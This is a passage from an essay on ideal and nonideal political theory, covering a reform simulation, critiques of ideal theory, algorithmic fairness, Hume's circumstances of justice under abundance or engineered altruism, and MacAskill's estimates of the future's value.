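This proposal takes the long term seriously without requiring a description of the perfect society. Its main difficulty is that flexibility also helps people who want to make things worse. A parliament that can easily repeal a bad law can just as easily repeal a good one. Barrett recognises this and wants institutions that make successful solutions more stable than failed ones. Designing them would require much of the knowledge about institutions that he thinks people lack, but not predictions about a distant society.

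### Simulating the choice

The arguments so far don't establish how often step-by-step reform gets stuck, or how much a society loses by pursuing an ideal. In *Pursuing social progress*, Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens (2026) try to estimate both with a computer model. They represent possible societies as the 1,089 squares of a 33-by-33 grid. Its two dimensions could stand for any features of a society, such as how many people share political power and how far the state controls the economy. The grid wraps around, so it has no edges where reform could get stuck. An algorithm places between one and nineteen peaks at random, makes one of them the highest, and gives the other squares values that change fairly smoothly between neighbours.

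Simulated reformers start on random squares and can move to any of the eight neighbouring squares. The model compares three strategies:

- *Problem-solving* reformers move to the most valuable neighbouring square, and stop when no neighbour is better than where they are.
- *Ideal-oriented* reformers know where the ideal is. They pick out the three neighbouring squares closest to it and move to the most valuable of those.
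- *Random* reformers wander, with a one-in-ten chance of stopping at each step until they reach the ideal.

The ideal-oriented reformers can therefore avoid some bad squares, but they can't plan a whole route. Hankins and colleagues think planning one would be unrealistic, since even on this small grid, most squares have hundreds of millions of possible paths to the ideal.

In the first experiment, every square is reachable, and the model runs 1.25 million reformers of each type. In the second, the algorithm removes between 3% and 39% of the squares to represent societies that are unrealisable in practice. Ideal-oriented reformers now get stuck if all three of the squares they are considering are missing. This experiment has 16.25 million reformers of each type. The random reformers did worse than both of the others on every measure in the first experiment. The results for the other two were:

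| Result | Problem-solving | Ideal-oriented |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the ideal, no gaps | 35% | 100% |
| Average final value, no gaps | 73% of the ideal | 100% |
| Reached the ideal, with gaps | 31% | 67% |
| Average final value, with gaps | 70% of the ideal | 79% |
| Average final value of those who fell short, with gaps | 56% of the ideal | 37% |
| Steps that made things worse, with gaps | none | 19% |
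| Ended lower than they started, with gaps | none | 6% |

Without gaps, the ideal-oriented strategy always succeeds, but 17% of its steps lead downwards, and its followers spend 12% of their journey below their starting point. If each step takes a generation, as theorists in this debate often suppose, about one generation in six would see its society get worse, and about one in eight would live in a society worse than the original one. The average value of the starting squares was already low, at less than a quarter of the ideal's.

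Hankins and colleagues were surprised to find that average value along the way was nearly the same for both strategies. This suggests that the main advantage of aiming for the ideal comes after a society reaches it, and goes to people who didn't make the sacrifices needed to get there. Whether those sacrifices are worthwhile depends on how long the society would stay at the ideal and how we weigh the interests of different generations.

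Gaps in the grid make pursuing an ideal much riskier. With 6% of the squares missing, 98% of ideal-oriented reformers reach it, but with about a third missing, only 39% do. Reaching the ideal can also involve many downward steps. In a sample of 100 ideal-oriented paths, 46 reached the ideal with no more than three downward steps, 32 reached it with more, and 22 fell short. On those 32 paths, an average of a third of the steps led downwards and a third were below the starting point.

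Hankins and colleagues describe the choice as one between two lotteries. Problem-solving involves no losses along the way and has a one-in-three chance of reaching the ideal; otherwise it ends in a society worth a bit more than half as much. Aiming for the ideal has about a 40% chance of reaching it with only occasional losses, a 26% chance of reaching it after long and serious losses, and a one-in-three chance of ending in a society worth, on average, around 40% as much. This second lottery has the better average outcome, but someone who most wanted to avoid a bad outcome would probably choose problem-solving.

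They do not claim that the model settles the matter or predicts what would happen in any real country. It assumes that everyone agrees about which societies are better, that the ideal never moves, and that ideal-oriented reformers know where it is. These assumptions favour the ideal-oriented strategy, and critics such as Gaus and Barrett reject them. The model also leaves out revolutions, since reformers can move only one square at a time, and it counts downward steps but does not measure their size.

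The figures also depend on the rules for when reformers get stuck. Ideal-oriented reformers would rarely get stuck if they could go around a gap, but Hankins and colleagues doubt that reformers are still aiming at the ideal if they move away from it without knowing that the detour leads back. The problem-solvers stop for good at the first local peak they reach, however low, whereas real reformers might search more widely or, as Barrett recommends, experiment. So the figures compare two fairly rigid strategies, and a mixture of them might do better than either.

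### Can an ideal show where to go?

Wiens, one of the model's designers, goes further in his 2025 book *From the Best to the Rest*, arguing that imagined ideal societies do not show people where to go. In the model, reformers know where the ideal is, but real theorists have to find it. As Hankins and colleagues point out, they do this by reflecting on principles in the abstract, not by surveying all possible societies and picking the best. If they could do such a survey, the reflection would be redundant. Without one, it is hard to see why the society they imagine should be the best that people can actually reach. In his earlier work on the feasibility frontier, Wiens concluded that people cannot reasonably expect long-term ideals to guide them to the best feasible society, and proposed that philosophers study actual social failures instead.

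In *Against Ideal Guidance*, where Wiens derives principles from basic values and facts about feasibility, he also argued that ideals are uninformative about which principles people should try to satisfy in unjust conditions. Eva Erman and Niklas Möller criticised this argument in 2022, and Wiens accepted that they were largely right. He now argues only that ideal theory is uninformative for certain purposes, and leaves open that it may be informative for others.

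The best answer to Wiens is that people don't start with a finished list of values, and may discover what they care about by imagining an ideal. Suppose a woman thinks that equality between the sexes means equal pay. She tries to describe a perfectly equal society, and notices that the women in it earn as much as men but still do nearly all the housework. She decides that this isn't equality, so she now ranks parental leave and childcare higher among the available reforms, even though she has no plan for reaching the ideal.

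Wiens can accept most of this, since he thinks idealistic models help people interpret the concepts they use to evaluate institutions. Barrett would add that she could have learned the same thing by imagining a much worse society or by looking at real households. Both replies seem right, but they imply that an ideal can indirectly affect which reforms people choose. She would still need other evidence to find out whether longer parental leave would lead men to do more of the housework.

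## What is an unachievable ideal good for?

People can rightly think an outcome would be best even when nobody can bring it about. Suppose a hospital has three donor kidneys and five patients who will die without one, and nobody can find more kidneys in time. It would be best if all five lived. That judgement is true, but "save all five" is useless as advice. The doctors can't follow it, and it doesn't help them choose among their options, because at least two patients will die whatever they do.

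To advise the doctors, someone has to know what else matters, such as who is sickest, who would gain the most years of life, and whether each patient should have an equal chance. Hamlin and Stemplowska (2012), in *Theory, Ideal Theory and the Theory of Ideals*, call the study of such values the "theory of ideals". It clarifies what each value consists in and how much of one is worth giving up for another, without regard to what is feasible, and it leaves the search for institutions that serve those values as a separate task.

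This kind of theory uses imaginary cases, but they don't have to be ideal. Doctors with unlimited kidneys would never need to weigh fairness against years of life, so imagining their hospital wouldn't teach anyone how to do it. It would be more useful to imagine two patients who are alike except that one would live ten years longer after a transplant, and ask whether the doctors should still toss a coin. Even if two such patients never turn up, the answer may help with the real five, much as Cohen wanted governments to consult principles of justice when choosing rules of regulation.

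### Knowledge without a use

Some truths about justice may have no bearing on any choice. Estlund thinks understanding them could still be valuable, and he rejects "practicalism", the view that only practical political theory has value. Frazer points out in *Utopophobia as a Vocation* that Estlund gives up many of the usual defences. Estlund doesn't rely on the chance that a theory will prove useful later, or on its value in training students. He also doesn't rely on the skill involved, since memorising a telephone book takes skill too and would be no great achievement.

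Estlund's main argument is a comparison with pure mathematics. Many mathematicians work out of curiosity, without looking for applications, and their work still seems worth doing. Estlund has no full account of why, but he tentatively proposes that it is valuable to understand something that is itself important. Justice is certainly important, but it may be so *because* it bears on how people should treat one another. If so, a truth about justice that has no bearing on anything people do might not share that importance.

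Frazer is willing to suppose that such knowledge has value, but he objects that many things are valuable and that a profession needs a reason to pursue these particular ones at public expense. A scholar can stay in the library while the city burns only because trained firefighters are on their way. Firefighters who only daydreamed about frictionless poles would fail everyone who relied on them. In Frazer's view, political philosophers have a similar duty to help citizens think about the choices they actually face. Philosophers may find their work valuable in itself, but so do people in most professions, and a democracy has to justify its spending with reasons that outsiders can share.

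The philosopher Adam Swift remarks that people rarely criticise violinists for failing to promote justice, and finds it odd to be harder on those who at least study it. Frazer can answer that society has given political philosophers, unlike violinists, the subject of politics. This is fair, though philosophers who set out to be useful may also become attached to a side and judge arguments less well.

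Frazer's conclusion is milder than his fire station example suggests. He accepts that individual philosophers may specialise in utopias if their work can reasonably be expected to inform or improve more practical thinking, and he objects only if all of them do so. He also accepts that nobody can predict which piece of ideal theory will prove useful. A funding committee will therefore never face Estlund's pure case, in which everyone *knows* that a theory is useless, and it could seldom use Frazer's duty to reject a particular project. The duty is better suited to judging a whole field, for instance by asking whether philosophers get published and hired for work on anything besides utopias.

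### Blame, regret and resistance

Defenders of unmet ideals also say they have practical uses, apart from any help they give in ranking reforms. One is assigning blame, though people can be blamed for missing a standard only if they could have met it. Nobody is to blame for the fact that three kidneys can't save five patients, but if the hospital is short of kidneys because thousands of people ignored a request to join the donor register, those people may share some blame.

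Regret doesn't depend on ability in this way. Doctors can reasonably regret deaths they could not have prevented, and their regret can have practical effects. If the managers record the two deaths as a loss, they have a reason to check whether they can save more patients when someone invents a better way to preserve organs, which they may not do if they define success as making good use of three kidneys. Estlund goes further and suggests that people should lament an injustice more the further it departs from the ideal, and that such fitting attitudes are part of virtue. But the managers need only think that the deaths are bad, which doesn't require a theory of perfect health care.

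Ideals may also help people to name what is wrong, but a very high standard can be poorly suited to this. Barrett imagines a country that confines members of one race to poverty. By the standard that people's prospects should depend only on their choices, not their talents, nearly everyone there is a victim, including most of the privileged caste. Describing the injustice in those terms would insult the people at the bottom. Barrett suggests appealing to the *lowest* standard that the country violates. The demanding ideal is necessary only in less urgent cases, such as when a privileged person whose only disadvantage is a lack of talent wonders whether this is unjust.

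Laurence claims that we need a standard of justice to judge how severe an injustice is, and so how far its victims may resist it. Barrett tests this claim by comparing two discoveries. In the first, a citizen who believed in strictly peaceful protest learns that people in her country are keeping slaves. She might reasonably conclude that force is permissible. In the second, a book persuades her that perfect justice is more demanding than she had thought, but she learns nothing new about her country. In both cases her country is further from her ideal than she had believed, but only the first discovery seems relevant to whether she may use force.

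This is persuasive when the change in theory is small. It is less clear when a libertarian becomes a socialist and starts to see ordinary employment as exploitation. She has adopted a different ideal, but she also thinks she has discovered an injustice that was there all along. Barrett accepts that an ideal can indirectly affect judgements of severity in this way.

### Does ideal theory hide oppression?

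The philosopher Charles Mills thought that ideal theory does harm. In *“Ideal Theory” as Ideology* (2005), he calls it partly ideological, meaning that it is among the ideas that "reflect, and contribute to perpetuating, illicit group privilege".

Walters sets out Mills's argument in *Non-ideal Theory as Ideology*. Ideal theorists rightly ask what justice is, but answer with a model society whose members are equals with no history of oppression. These people reason well, their families, courts and markets work as they should, and everyone obeys the rules. The theorists put off dealing with actual oppression until they have finished the model, and then never get round to it. Mills thinks this omission suits the middle- and upper-class white men who are over-represented in philosophy, because their own lives are closest to the model.

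Mills accepts that every theorist has to leave out detail, but he objects to assumptions that are false of real societies and hide what theorists most need to explain. As evidence that philosophers have neglected race, he cites a five-volume collection of 88 essays on Rawls, published in 1999, in which only one essay is about race. He also cites Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which makes the rectification of past injustice one of its three basic principles but led to little discussion of reparations. Walters counted 18 mentions of "reparations" in works citing Nozick's book in its first decade, and 293 between 2004 and 2014. The increase is hard to interpret without the total number of works citing the book. The neglect is real, but idealised models may not have caused it, since philosophers who ignored race might have done so with any method.

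Stahl (2022), in *What (if anything) is ideological about ideal theory?*, argues that Mills has not shown that ideal theory *must* mislead people. A theorist can begin with a model of justice and still develop a detailed account of domination for use in actual societies. Stahl takes Mills's point about history more seriously. Rawls wanted an ideal that people could reach from where they are, and no society they can reach will have a past free of injustice. Even a fully just United States would have to decide how to remember slavery and compensate for its effects, so a model without that history leaves out part of what justice requires. An unachievable ideal is less vulnerable to this objection, because someone who uses a society with no history of slavery purely as a standard of comparison does not claim that anyone could reach it.

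Stahl himself thinks the problem is that ideal theorists assume a word like "justice" has a fixed meaning regardless of people's political practices, which makes it harder for subordinate groups to challenge how powerful people use it. But abstract theory can also serve the oppressed. Táíwò (2022), in *Uncommon Features*, gives the example of the philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who responded to racial and colonial domination with work that resembles ideal theory.

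Walters redirects Mills's accusation at nonideal theory, using the example of employers' power over workers. In *Private Government*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson recommends making it easier to leave a job, limiting employers by law, giving workers constitutional rights, and giving them a voice in the firm. A theorist who considers only gradual and currently feasible reforms can assess all of these. But this restriction excludes replacing capitalism before anyone has argued against it, and so may protect an unjust system. Walters largely agrees with Anderson's remedies and objects only to ruling out the alternatives in advance. Matthew Adams had already made a related charge, that the demand for practically useful theory reflects the attitudes of markets and managers.

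Both accusations depend on how many philosophers work in the same way. A theorist who models a society without racism hides very little if her colleagues are studying racism, and one who compares labour laws doesn't stop others from thinking about the end of capitalism. Mills and Walters also say little about how these theories affect people outside philosophy, which is mainly where the theories would have to do their harm. Walters thinks the debate about method has become ideological too, because it distracts philosophers from more pressing problems. He recommends that they move between the two approaches.

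### Matching a just world in an unjust one

In machine learning, people have built ideals of fairness into working systems, which makes the harm easier to trace. Companies and governments use these systems to help decide whom to hire or release from prison. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) describes much of the research on making them fair as small-scale ideal theory. Researchers choose a feature they would expect in a fair world, such as equal success rates for men and women. They write a formula, called a fairness metric, for how far a system's decisions depart from that feature, then adjust the system to reduce the gap.

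Fazelpour and Lipton cite a 2018 study by Lipton and others that used admissions data from a graduate programme in computer science. The study examined algorithms designed to have two features of a fair world. They ignore each applicant's gender, and they accept women and men at the same rate (demographic parity). To equalise the rates without using gender, an algorithm has to rely on clues to it, such as an applicant's subfield. It therefore favours subfields that more women choose, such as human–computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning.

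A made-up department has 200 applicants for 60 places. At first it accepts 20% of applicants in human–computer interaction and 40% in machine learning. If it can change only these two rates, it reaches parity by accepting 30% in each.

| Applicants | Number | Accepted at first | Accepted under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, human–computer interaction | 80 | 16 | 24 |
| Women, machine learning | 20 | 8 | 6 |
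| Men, human–computer interaction | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Men, machine learning | 80 | 32 | 24 |
| All women | 100 | 24 | 30 |
| All men | 100 | 36 | 30 |

The department now accepts equal numbers of women and men, but it accepts fewer women in machine learning, the subfield that most lacks them, and gives future female applicants a reason to avoid that subfield. This is a second-best problem because ignoring gender might be harmless in a just world, but here it prevents the department from directly helping the women in machine learning.

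Fairness metrics can also miss injustices. A judge who denies parole to every prisoner without reading their files treats all groups equally but wrongs each prisoner. A metric that measures only the size of a gap also cannot distinguish between gaps with different causes. In American higher education, a gap in representation that appears to favour East Asian students over white students arose despite discrimination against East Asian students, while the gap between white and Black students results from discrimination.

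Different metrics can also conflict. Suppose 50 out of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, but only 20 out of 100 in another. A bank's test approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't, in both groups. In the first group, 40 of the 50 people it approves will repay, but in the second only 16 of 32 will. The error rates are equal, but approval is a much better sign of repayment in the first group. When groups repay at different rates, an imperfect test can't equalise both the error rates and the share of approved applicants who repay.

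Fazelpour and Lipton argue that such results show only that a single decision-maker who controls nothing but her own predictions can't end every disparity at once, not that fairness is impossible, as some people conclude. They also take the results to confirm that the world is not ideal, but this doesn't quite follow. Older people have more heart attacks than younger ones, so the same conflict could arise in a medical test without any injustice.

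They recommend starting with people's actual complaints, finding out what causes the problem and who is responsible for changing it, and studying the effects of a proposed remedy over time. Following Anderson, they treat ideals as hypotheses about solutions, to be revised if they don't work. Metrics are still useful for finding disparities that someone should investigate. But a company may treat a good score as proof of fairness, as the hiring platform Pymetrics did when it used a single parity metric to claim that its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias".

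Later the same year, Estrada's *Ideal theory in AI ethics* (2020) extended the criticism from fairness metrics to AI ethics as a field, including its work on transparency, accountability and autonomous weapons. Estrada also offered two explanations for the appeal of ideals. Scholars from different disciplines can easily agree that fairness is a virtue and collaborate on a model of it, but find it much harder to agree on what it requires in a particular case. Abstract work also lets them avoid awkward questions about the technology companies that help fund the field. These explanations are plausible, but Estrada supports them mainly with observations from inside the field. Someone could test them by checking whether researchers with industry funding are more likely than others to study abstract metrics instead of the effects of systems already in use.

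## Would justice still apply under abundance or engineered altruism?

A department with 200 applicants for 60 places needs a fair way to choose among them. If it could teach them all, nobody would need to ask whether its admissions were fair. Some philosophers think that all justice depends on shortages like this one, and on people caring more about themselves than others. If they are right, a society that became rich or kind enough would have no use for justice, and nobody could call it unjust.

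### Hume's extremes

The classic argument comes from David Hume's *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume imagines that nature supplies everything people could want without any work. Nobody there would have invented property, he thinks, because someone who lost her fruit to a neighbour could reach for more. He finds the same pattern in real life. Nobody owns the air, and in some countries people own water but not land, because land is plentiful there and water is not.

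He then supposes that goods are as scarce as they are now, but that everyone cares as much about others as about themselves. Nobody would need to extract a promise of help, since a neighbour would already want to give it. The exception is help that would harm the neighbour more than it benefited the recipient, which a generous recipient would refuse. Hume thinks close families come near to this. Religious enthusiasts have tried holding their goods in common, but went back to private property when their selfishness returned.

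Rules of property are equally useless in extreme want. Hume doesn't blame shipwrecked people for seizing whatever will save them, or a good man stranded among ruffians for arming himself with somebody else's sword. He concludes that justice exists because it is useful, so making it useless would "totally destroy its essence".

Hume was thinking mainly of property. Rawls called the conditions that make human cooperation both possible and necessary the "circumstances of justice". He included conflicts between people's plans and beliefs as well as moderate scarcity. He compared justice to physical courage, which people have no occasion to show if nothing threatens them. He thought saints who all served one clearly defined religious goal would never argue about justice, because the goal would settle every question.

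### Is justice absent or only unneeded?

Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial about Justice?*, thinks these arguments treat three separate questions as one: when people need rules of justice, when such rules will emerge, and when the standard of justice applies. Hume may be right that only selfish people facing scarcity would have invented the rules, but the standard could still apply to other people.

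Suppose a village has one well and not quite enough water. At first it fines anyone who takes more than a fair share. Later the fines end, but people still take only their share as long as others do. Eventually each villager would take only a fair share whatever the others did. The standard is the same throughout, but by the end the villagers need no rules to enforce it. Estlund would say that they have become just and that justice still applies to them, because they still want more water than there is.

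Estlund also denies that conflict requires a moral fault. In one of his cases, several people each have a parent dying of a curable disease, but there is only one dose of the medicine. Wanting one's own parent to have it is hardly a vice, yet who should get it is plainly a question of justice. Disagreement can also raise questions of justice, as when two people both want a bridge over a river but have irreconcilable views about how to build it. Estlund agrees that justice would not apply if people had neither competing aims nor conflicting judgements, but he holds that it needs only one of them.

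Mandle reports that Cohen likewise thought the circumstances in which questions of justice arise do not show what justice is. *The circumstances of justice* argues that Hume's conditions, the standard list, are neither necessary nor sufficient. They are not sufficient because they can hold in a Hobbesian state of nature, where people have no common authority and no justice exists between them.

Hume's own example of famine counts against him. He asks whether starving people who forced an equal division of bread would be doing anything criminal, and expects readers to say no, because the rules of property have lapsed. But most people would judge an equal division very differently from one in which the strongest man ate everything, so some standard of fairness seems to apply even when the rules of property do not.

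### Would perfect people need a government?

James Madison wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary." Gregory Kavka disagreed in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (1995). His angels have excellent motives but limited knowledge. They may disagree about how far a moral principle extends or how it applies to a particular case. Their desires can also bias which evidence they look for, so they may hold mistaken beliefs that suit them. Most would be willing to compromise, but some would refuse because they rank another value above agreement. These "uncompromisers" would tend to win their disputes, so others would copy them, until society was full of conflicts that nobody would settle.

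Other reasons do not depend on moral conflict. Rogers, in *Government Is Not a Necessary Evil*, observes that morality does not determine which side of the road to drive on, so even people without sin would need some authority to choose. Rawls thought that just people would pay for public goods only if they knew that others were paying too, and that enforcement gives them this assurance.

In *Why Not Anarchism?* (2022), Brennan and Freiman reply that perfect people could solve these problems without a state, which they define as a body that claims a monopoly on legitimate coercion. They answer Rawls with a special kind of contract. Suppose an organiser needs $100,000 for a project and asks people for $100 each. If she raises too little, she returns everyone's money with a $10 bonus. A contributor who values the project at $150 then gains $10 if it fails and $50 if it succeeds. A selfish person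 might still hold back, hoping to get the whole $150 at other people's expense. But a just person doesn't want a free ride, and was only worried about paying when others didn't.

Against Kavka, Brennan and Freiman suggest private arbitration, which baseball players and their teams already use to settle salaries. Kavka had anticipated this, arguing that angels who care about something more than about keeping agreements will refuse to be bound by the arbitrator or will defy the ruling, and that forcing them to obey amounts to government. Brennan and Freiman answer that people who trample on others to get their way are not morally perfect, and that if such people did exist, they would fight to control the state.

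Brennan and Freiman are persuasive about a neighbour with a noisy saw, but less so about disputes over life and death. Someone who sincerely believes that experiments on animals are murder may think it wrong to accept a ruling that permits them, and it is hard to call her imperfect for that reason alone. A state might restrain her, or she might win an election and use its power against the scientists. Brennan and Freiman admit that their prediction is speculative, and say that if the state and anarchy do equally well, anarchy is preferable because coercion needs a justification. Chahboun (2024) argues in *The moral benefits of coercion* that state coercion benefits even perfect people morally, partly by making fewer demands on their will. This justification doesn't depend on whether the state gets better compliance.

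A different complaint is that theories about perfect people are not about politics. In *Skepticism about Unconstrained Utopianism*, Hall (2016) notes that Cohen's camping trip and Brennan's cartoon village both contain flawless characters but support opposite principles. He argues that to choose between them we have to ask which better represents the activity we want guidance about, and that a model without the central features of politics can't guide political life.

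Estlund answers that the complaint relies on a definition. Suppose someone showed that no society can be fully just while police and criminal courts play a large part in it. If "politics" means police and courts, this conclusion would not be political philosophy, but it could still be the truth about justice. He adds that his own view requires people to behave better but doesn't assume they will. This is a good reply to the charge that such a theory is false, but it doesn't answer Hall's point about guidance, because a legislature still has to run the police.

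### What stays scarce

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explores a modern version of Hume's abundance, a "solved world" where machines do every job better and more cheaply than people. He mainly asks what would give life a purpose there. In the most extreme version, people can rearrange matter and their own minds almost at will unless somebody else stops them, so there could still be plenty of conflict.

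Hume thought a good needs no owner if anyone who loses it can easily get another just as valuable. Food, clothes and medicine might meet this condition in a solved world, but status would not. The economist Fred Hirsch called goods "positional" when their value depends on how much other people have, and no technology can put more than a tenth of the population in the richest tenth. Bostrom points out that people who want to be richer than others would have a reason to keep working however rich they became. A society could create more ways to excel, such as thousands of games that each have a champion, but this would help only people who don't care which games are most admired.

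Unique things are also scarce, because a copy can't always replace them. A perfect copy of a beach would satisfy someone who wants the view, but not someone who wants the beach where her parents met. Scarcity doesn't show that anyone has a claim to a share, whether the scarce thing is admiration or a beach. Few people think justice requires that everyone be admired equally, but many would object if one family fenced off every famous beach.

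Abundance does even less to reduce conflict over political control. A territory can have only one set of laws at a time, and a larger share of power for one group leaves less for the rest. Control might also matter more than it does now, because people whose labour nobody needs can't go on strike. Bostrom and Carl Shulman have discussed a further difficulty that digital minds would add. If such minds could vote and copy themselves in minutes, a rule of one vote each would give the most votes to whoever made the most copies.

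Land, energy and matter are also finite, even in space. The Sun gives off roughly twenty trillion times as much power as people now use. If human power use grew by 2% a year, it would reach the Sun's entire output in about 1,550 years. Growth may stop long before then, but a population that can copy itself could grow much faster.

Hume noted that defenders of the freedom of the seas argued that ships do not use up the ocean. He thought others still claimed exclusive control of it because the advantages of navigation, unlike the water, are limited. Similarly, people might leave space open to everyone while it seems limitless, but the first arrivals might then take what later people turn out to need. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, though lawyers dispute whether it allows companies to own what they mine there. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025)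 lists the governance of space among the decisions that people could usefully improve now.

Latecomers are in a weak position on Hume's account, because people who don't yet exist can offer nothing in return for restraint. *The Circumstances of Intergenerational Justice* (Brandstedt 2015) examines the worry that justice between generations is therefore meaningless. The worry is much less serious on Estlund's account, because the conflict between the aims of early settlers and later generations is enough to raise a question of justice, even if the two groups can never bargain.

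### Changing what people want

Production alone can't bring about Hume's abundance, since people would also have to stop wanting things that only a few can have. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu consider changing human motives, though their concern is survival. They argue that people evolved to care about small groups and the near future, whereas modern technology lets a few people kill millions and creates problems, such as climate change, that billions must solve together. They support moral education but also want scientists to look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

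If such a treatment existed, it would weaken the argument that human nature makes a demand impossible to meet. On Wiens's test, someone who repeatedly tries in good faith to be more generous, and always fails, is unable to do it. But if a safe pill would enable her to succeed, and she can take it, she can become more generous by next month. The dispute would then shift from what she can do to whether she has a duty to take the pill or a right to refuse it, just as people may refuse some medical treatments that would help others. The pill changes less for Estlund, because he never thought that ordinary selfishness cancelled the duty to be generous.

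The philosopher John Harris objected that virtue requires the freedom to do wrong, so a treatment that removed this freedom would not make people morally better. Persson and Savulescu replied that naturally kind people are no less free than others, so making someone kinder need not make her less free. They also imagined a "God Machine" that alters people's intentions only when someone is about to do something terrible, such as commit murder. The machine would prevent murders, but it would not make would-be murderers just.

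Engineered altruism, too, could either help to achieve justice or make it inapplicable, and Estlund's case of the single dose illustrates the difference. One kind of engineering might leave people desperate to save their own parents but willing to accept a fair lottery. Their aims would still conflict, but they would settle the conflict justly, so the engineering would have helped to achieve justice. Another kind might make them indifferent to whose parent survives. Nobody would then have a competing claim to press, and they would be more like Rawls's saints.

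If Estlund is right, justice can't be the reason to prefer the first treatment. He argues that a standard can't be used to condemn the conditions it needs in order to apply, so we can't appeal to justice to condemn people for having conflicting aims or to favour a world without such aims. Someone could still object that the second treatment destroys love between parents and children, or that a government had no right to impose it.

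The problem is worse if only some people become generous. Suppose a company alters its workers, or designs digital ones, so that they want only to serve. Rawls rejects principles that people could not live with for a lifetime, but these workers could live with almost anything. He could answer that nobody choosing principles from behind the veil of ignorance would risk becoming such a worker. That answer assumes that the workers count among the free and equal people whom the principles are for, which the company would deny.

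Stephen Petersen has argued that making artificial people who enjoy serving could be permissible, since they would be doing what they want. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reply that designers should give any AI with human moral status a proper sense of its own worth, so that it does not sacrifice itself for trivial human purposes. The disagreement depends on whether a being can have interests it doesn't care about. If it can, the servants' interests may conflict with the company's even though no servant complains, and Estlund's condition for justice is met. If a being's interests are only what it wants, there is no conflict, and the remaining objection is to creating beings with those wants.

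Hume imagined rational creatures so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought we would owe them gentle treatment but not justice, and that they could own nothing except by our permission. His reasoning would apply to obedient digital minds, and equally to humans living among machines far more powerful than themselves. Anyone who thinks those humans could still have a just claim to their homes has to reject the view that justice exists only where the strong find it useful.

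## How do estimates of the future's value define the best feasible future?

Humans who kept their homes among far more powerful machines would be luckier than Hume's defenceless creatures, but their future could still be much worse than it might have been. To say how much worse, we have to decide how good it could have been. The philosopher William MacAskill tries to do this in *Better Futures*, a series of essays that Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published in August 2025. He thinks humanity will probably get through this century, but that the future will then be less than a tenth as good as the best feasible one.

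MacAskill divides the future's expected value into two factors. *Surviving* is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction or a takeover by AI systems that create nothing worthwhile. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if we avoid such a loss. People who want to improve the long-term future mostly work on survival, but MacAskill argues that flourishing is about as important.

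### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, defines the terms:

- A *best feasible future* is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. In other words, there is only about a one-in-10,000 chance of a better one.
- A *near-best future*, or *eutopia*, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future.
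- A *mostly-great future* has at least 50% of that value.

On this scale, extinction is worth 0 and a best feasible future is worth 1. A future is worth 0.3, for example, if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill mean these comparisons as judgements about value. They allow that it could be wrong to take such a gamble with other people's lives even if the gamble is worth more than the certain future.

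A percentile also depends on whose probabilities we use. If we used a reader's own current estimates, she could never discover that she had been wrong about the best feasible future. And if we recalculated the percentile after every improvement, an action that made all futures better would also raise the standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore fix the benchmark using the probabilities of an imagined observer who is much better informed than we are but can't predict chaotic details. As a result, people estimating flourishing have to guess the benchmark as well as the future.

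### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill test their scale on a future they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They have replaced war with bargaining and restored the natural environment, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Most of us would surely prefer a guarantee of this future to a 60% chance of something better and a 40% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that judgement intuitive too, but they conclude that it is probably mistaken.

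One of their reasons is historical. For thousands of years, most people lived in societies with practices such as slavery and the subjugation of women, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. Religious conservatives, environmentalists and socialists disagree about what is wrong with the present world, but each can think the world has lost much of its potential value. A happy and wealthy society could make similar mistakes without noticing.

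The citizens of a future society might fill their lives with friendship, learning and achievement. If conscious experience is all that matters, they may be wasting resources that could have supported far more happiness. But if friendship and learning matter in themselves, a society that devoted its resources to machines in a state of bliss would lose almost all the value it could have had. People disagree just as much about the right population size. Even a generally free society might ban some of the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural.

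### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, so that one low score makes the whole value low. Suppose a future scores 0.95 on four factors and 0.05 on a fifth. Its average score is 0.77, but its value is 0.95⁴ × 0.05, or about 0.04.

In their simplest model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the factors are independent. With five factors, the expected value is 0.5 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.03. Even a future that does better than three quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034. They use the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future in this example, though their definition specifies the 99.99th. The choice makes a noticeable difference:

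| Benchmark | Value in the model | Expected value as a share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 6.5% |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 4.9% |
| Every factor perfect | 1 | 3.1% |

The model illustrates how a future could go wrong, but it is not evidence that the future has this structure. Its assumption that the factors are independent is especially doubtful, because people who think carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about population size too. If all five factors always took the same value, each would still average 0.5, but the expected value of the future would be one sixth, or about 0.17. That is 26% of the original benchmark of 0.64, up from 5% when the factors are independent. Recalculating the percentile would raise the benchmark to almost 1 and lower the share to 17%, which shows why Moorhouse and MacAskill want to hold the benchmark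 fixed.

MacAskill notes that a single decision-maker would make the factors succeed or fail together, which is an argument for centralised power. He says he is torn, though, because he also shares the usual liberal reasons for opposing centralised power. He wrote this in a reply to comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the post that launched his series.

### Why the target may be narrow

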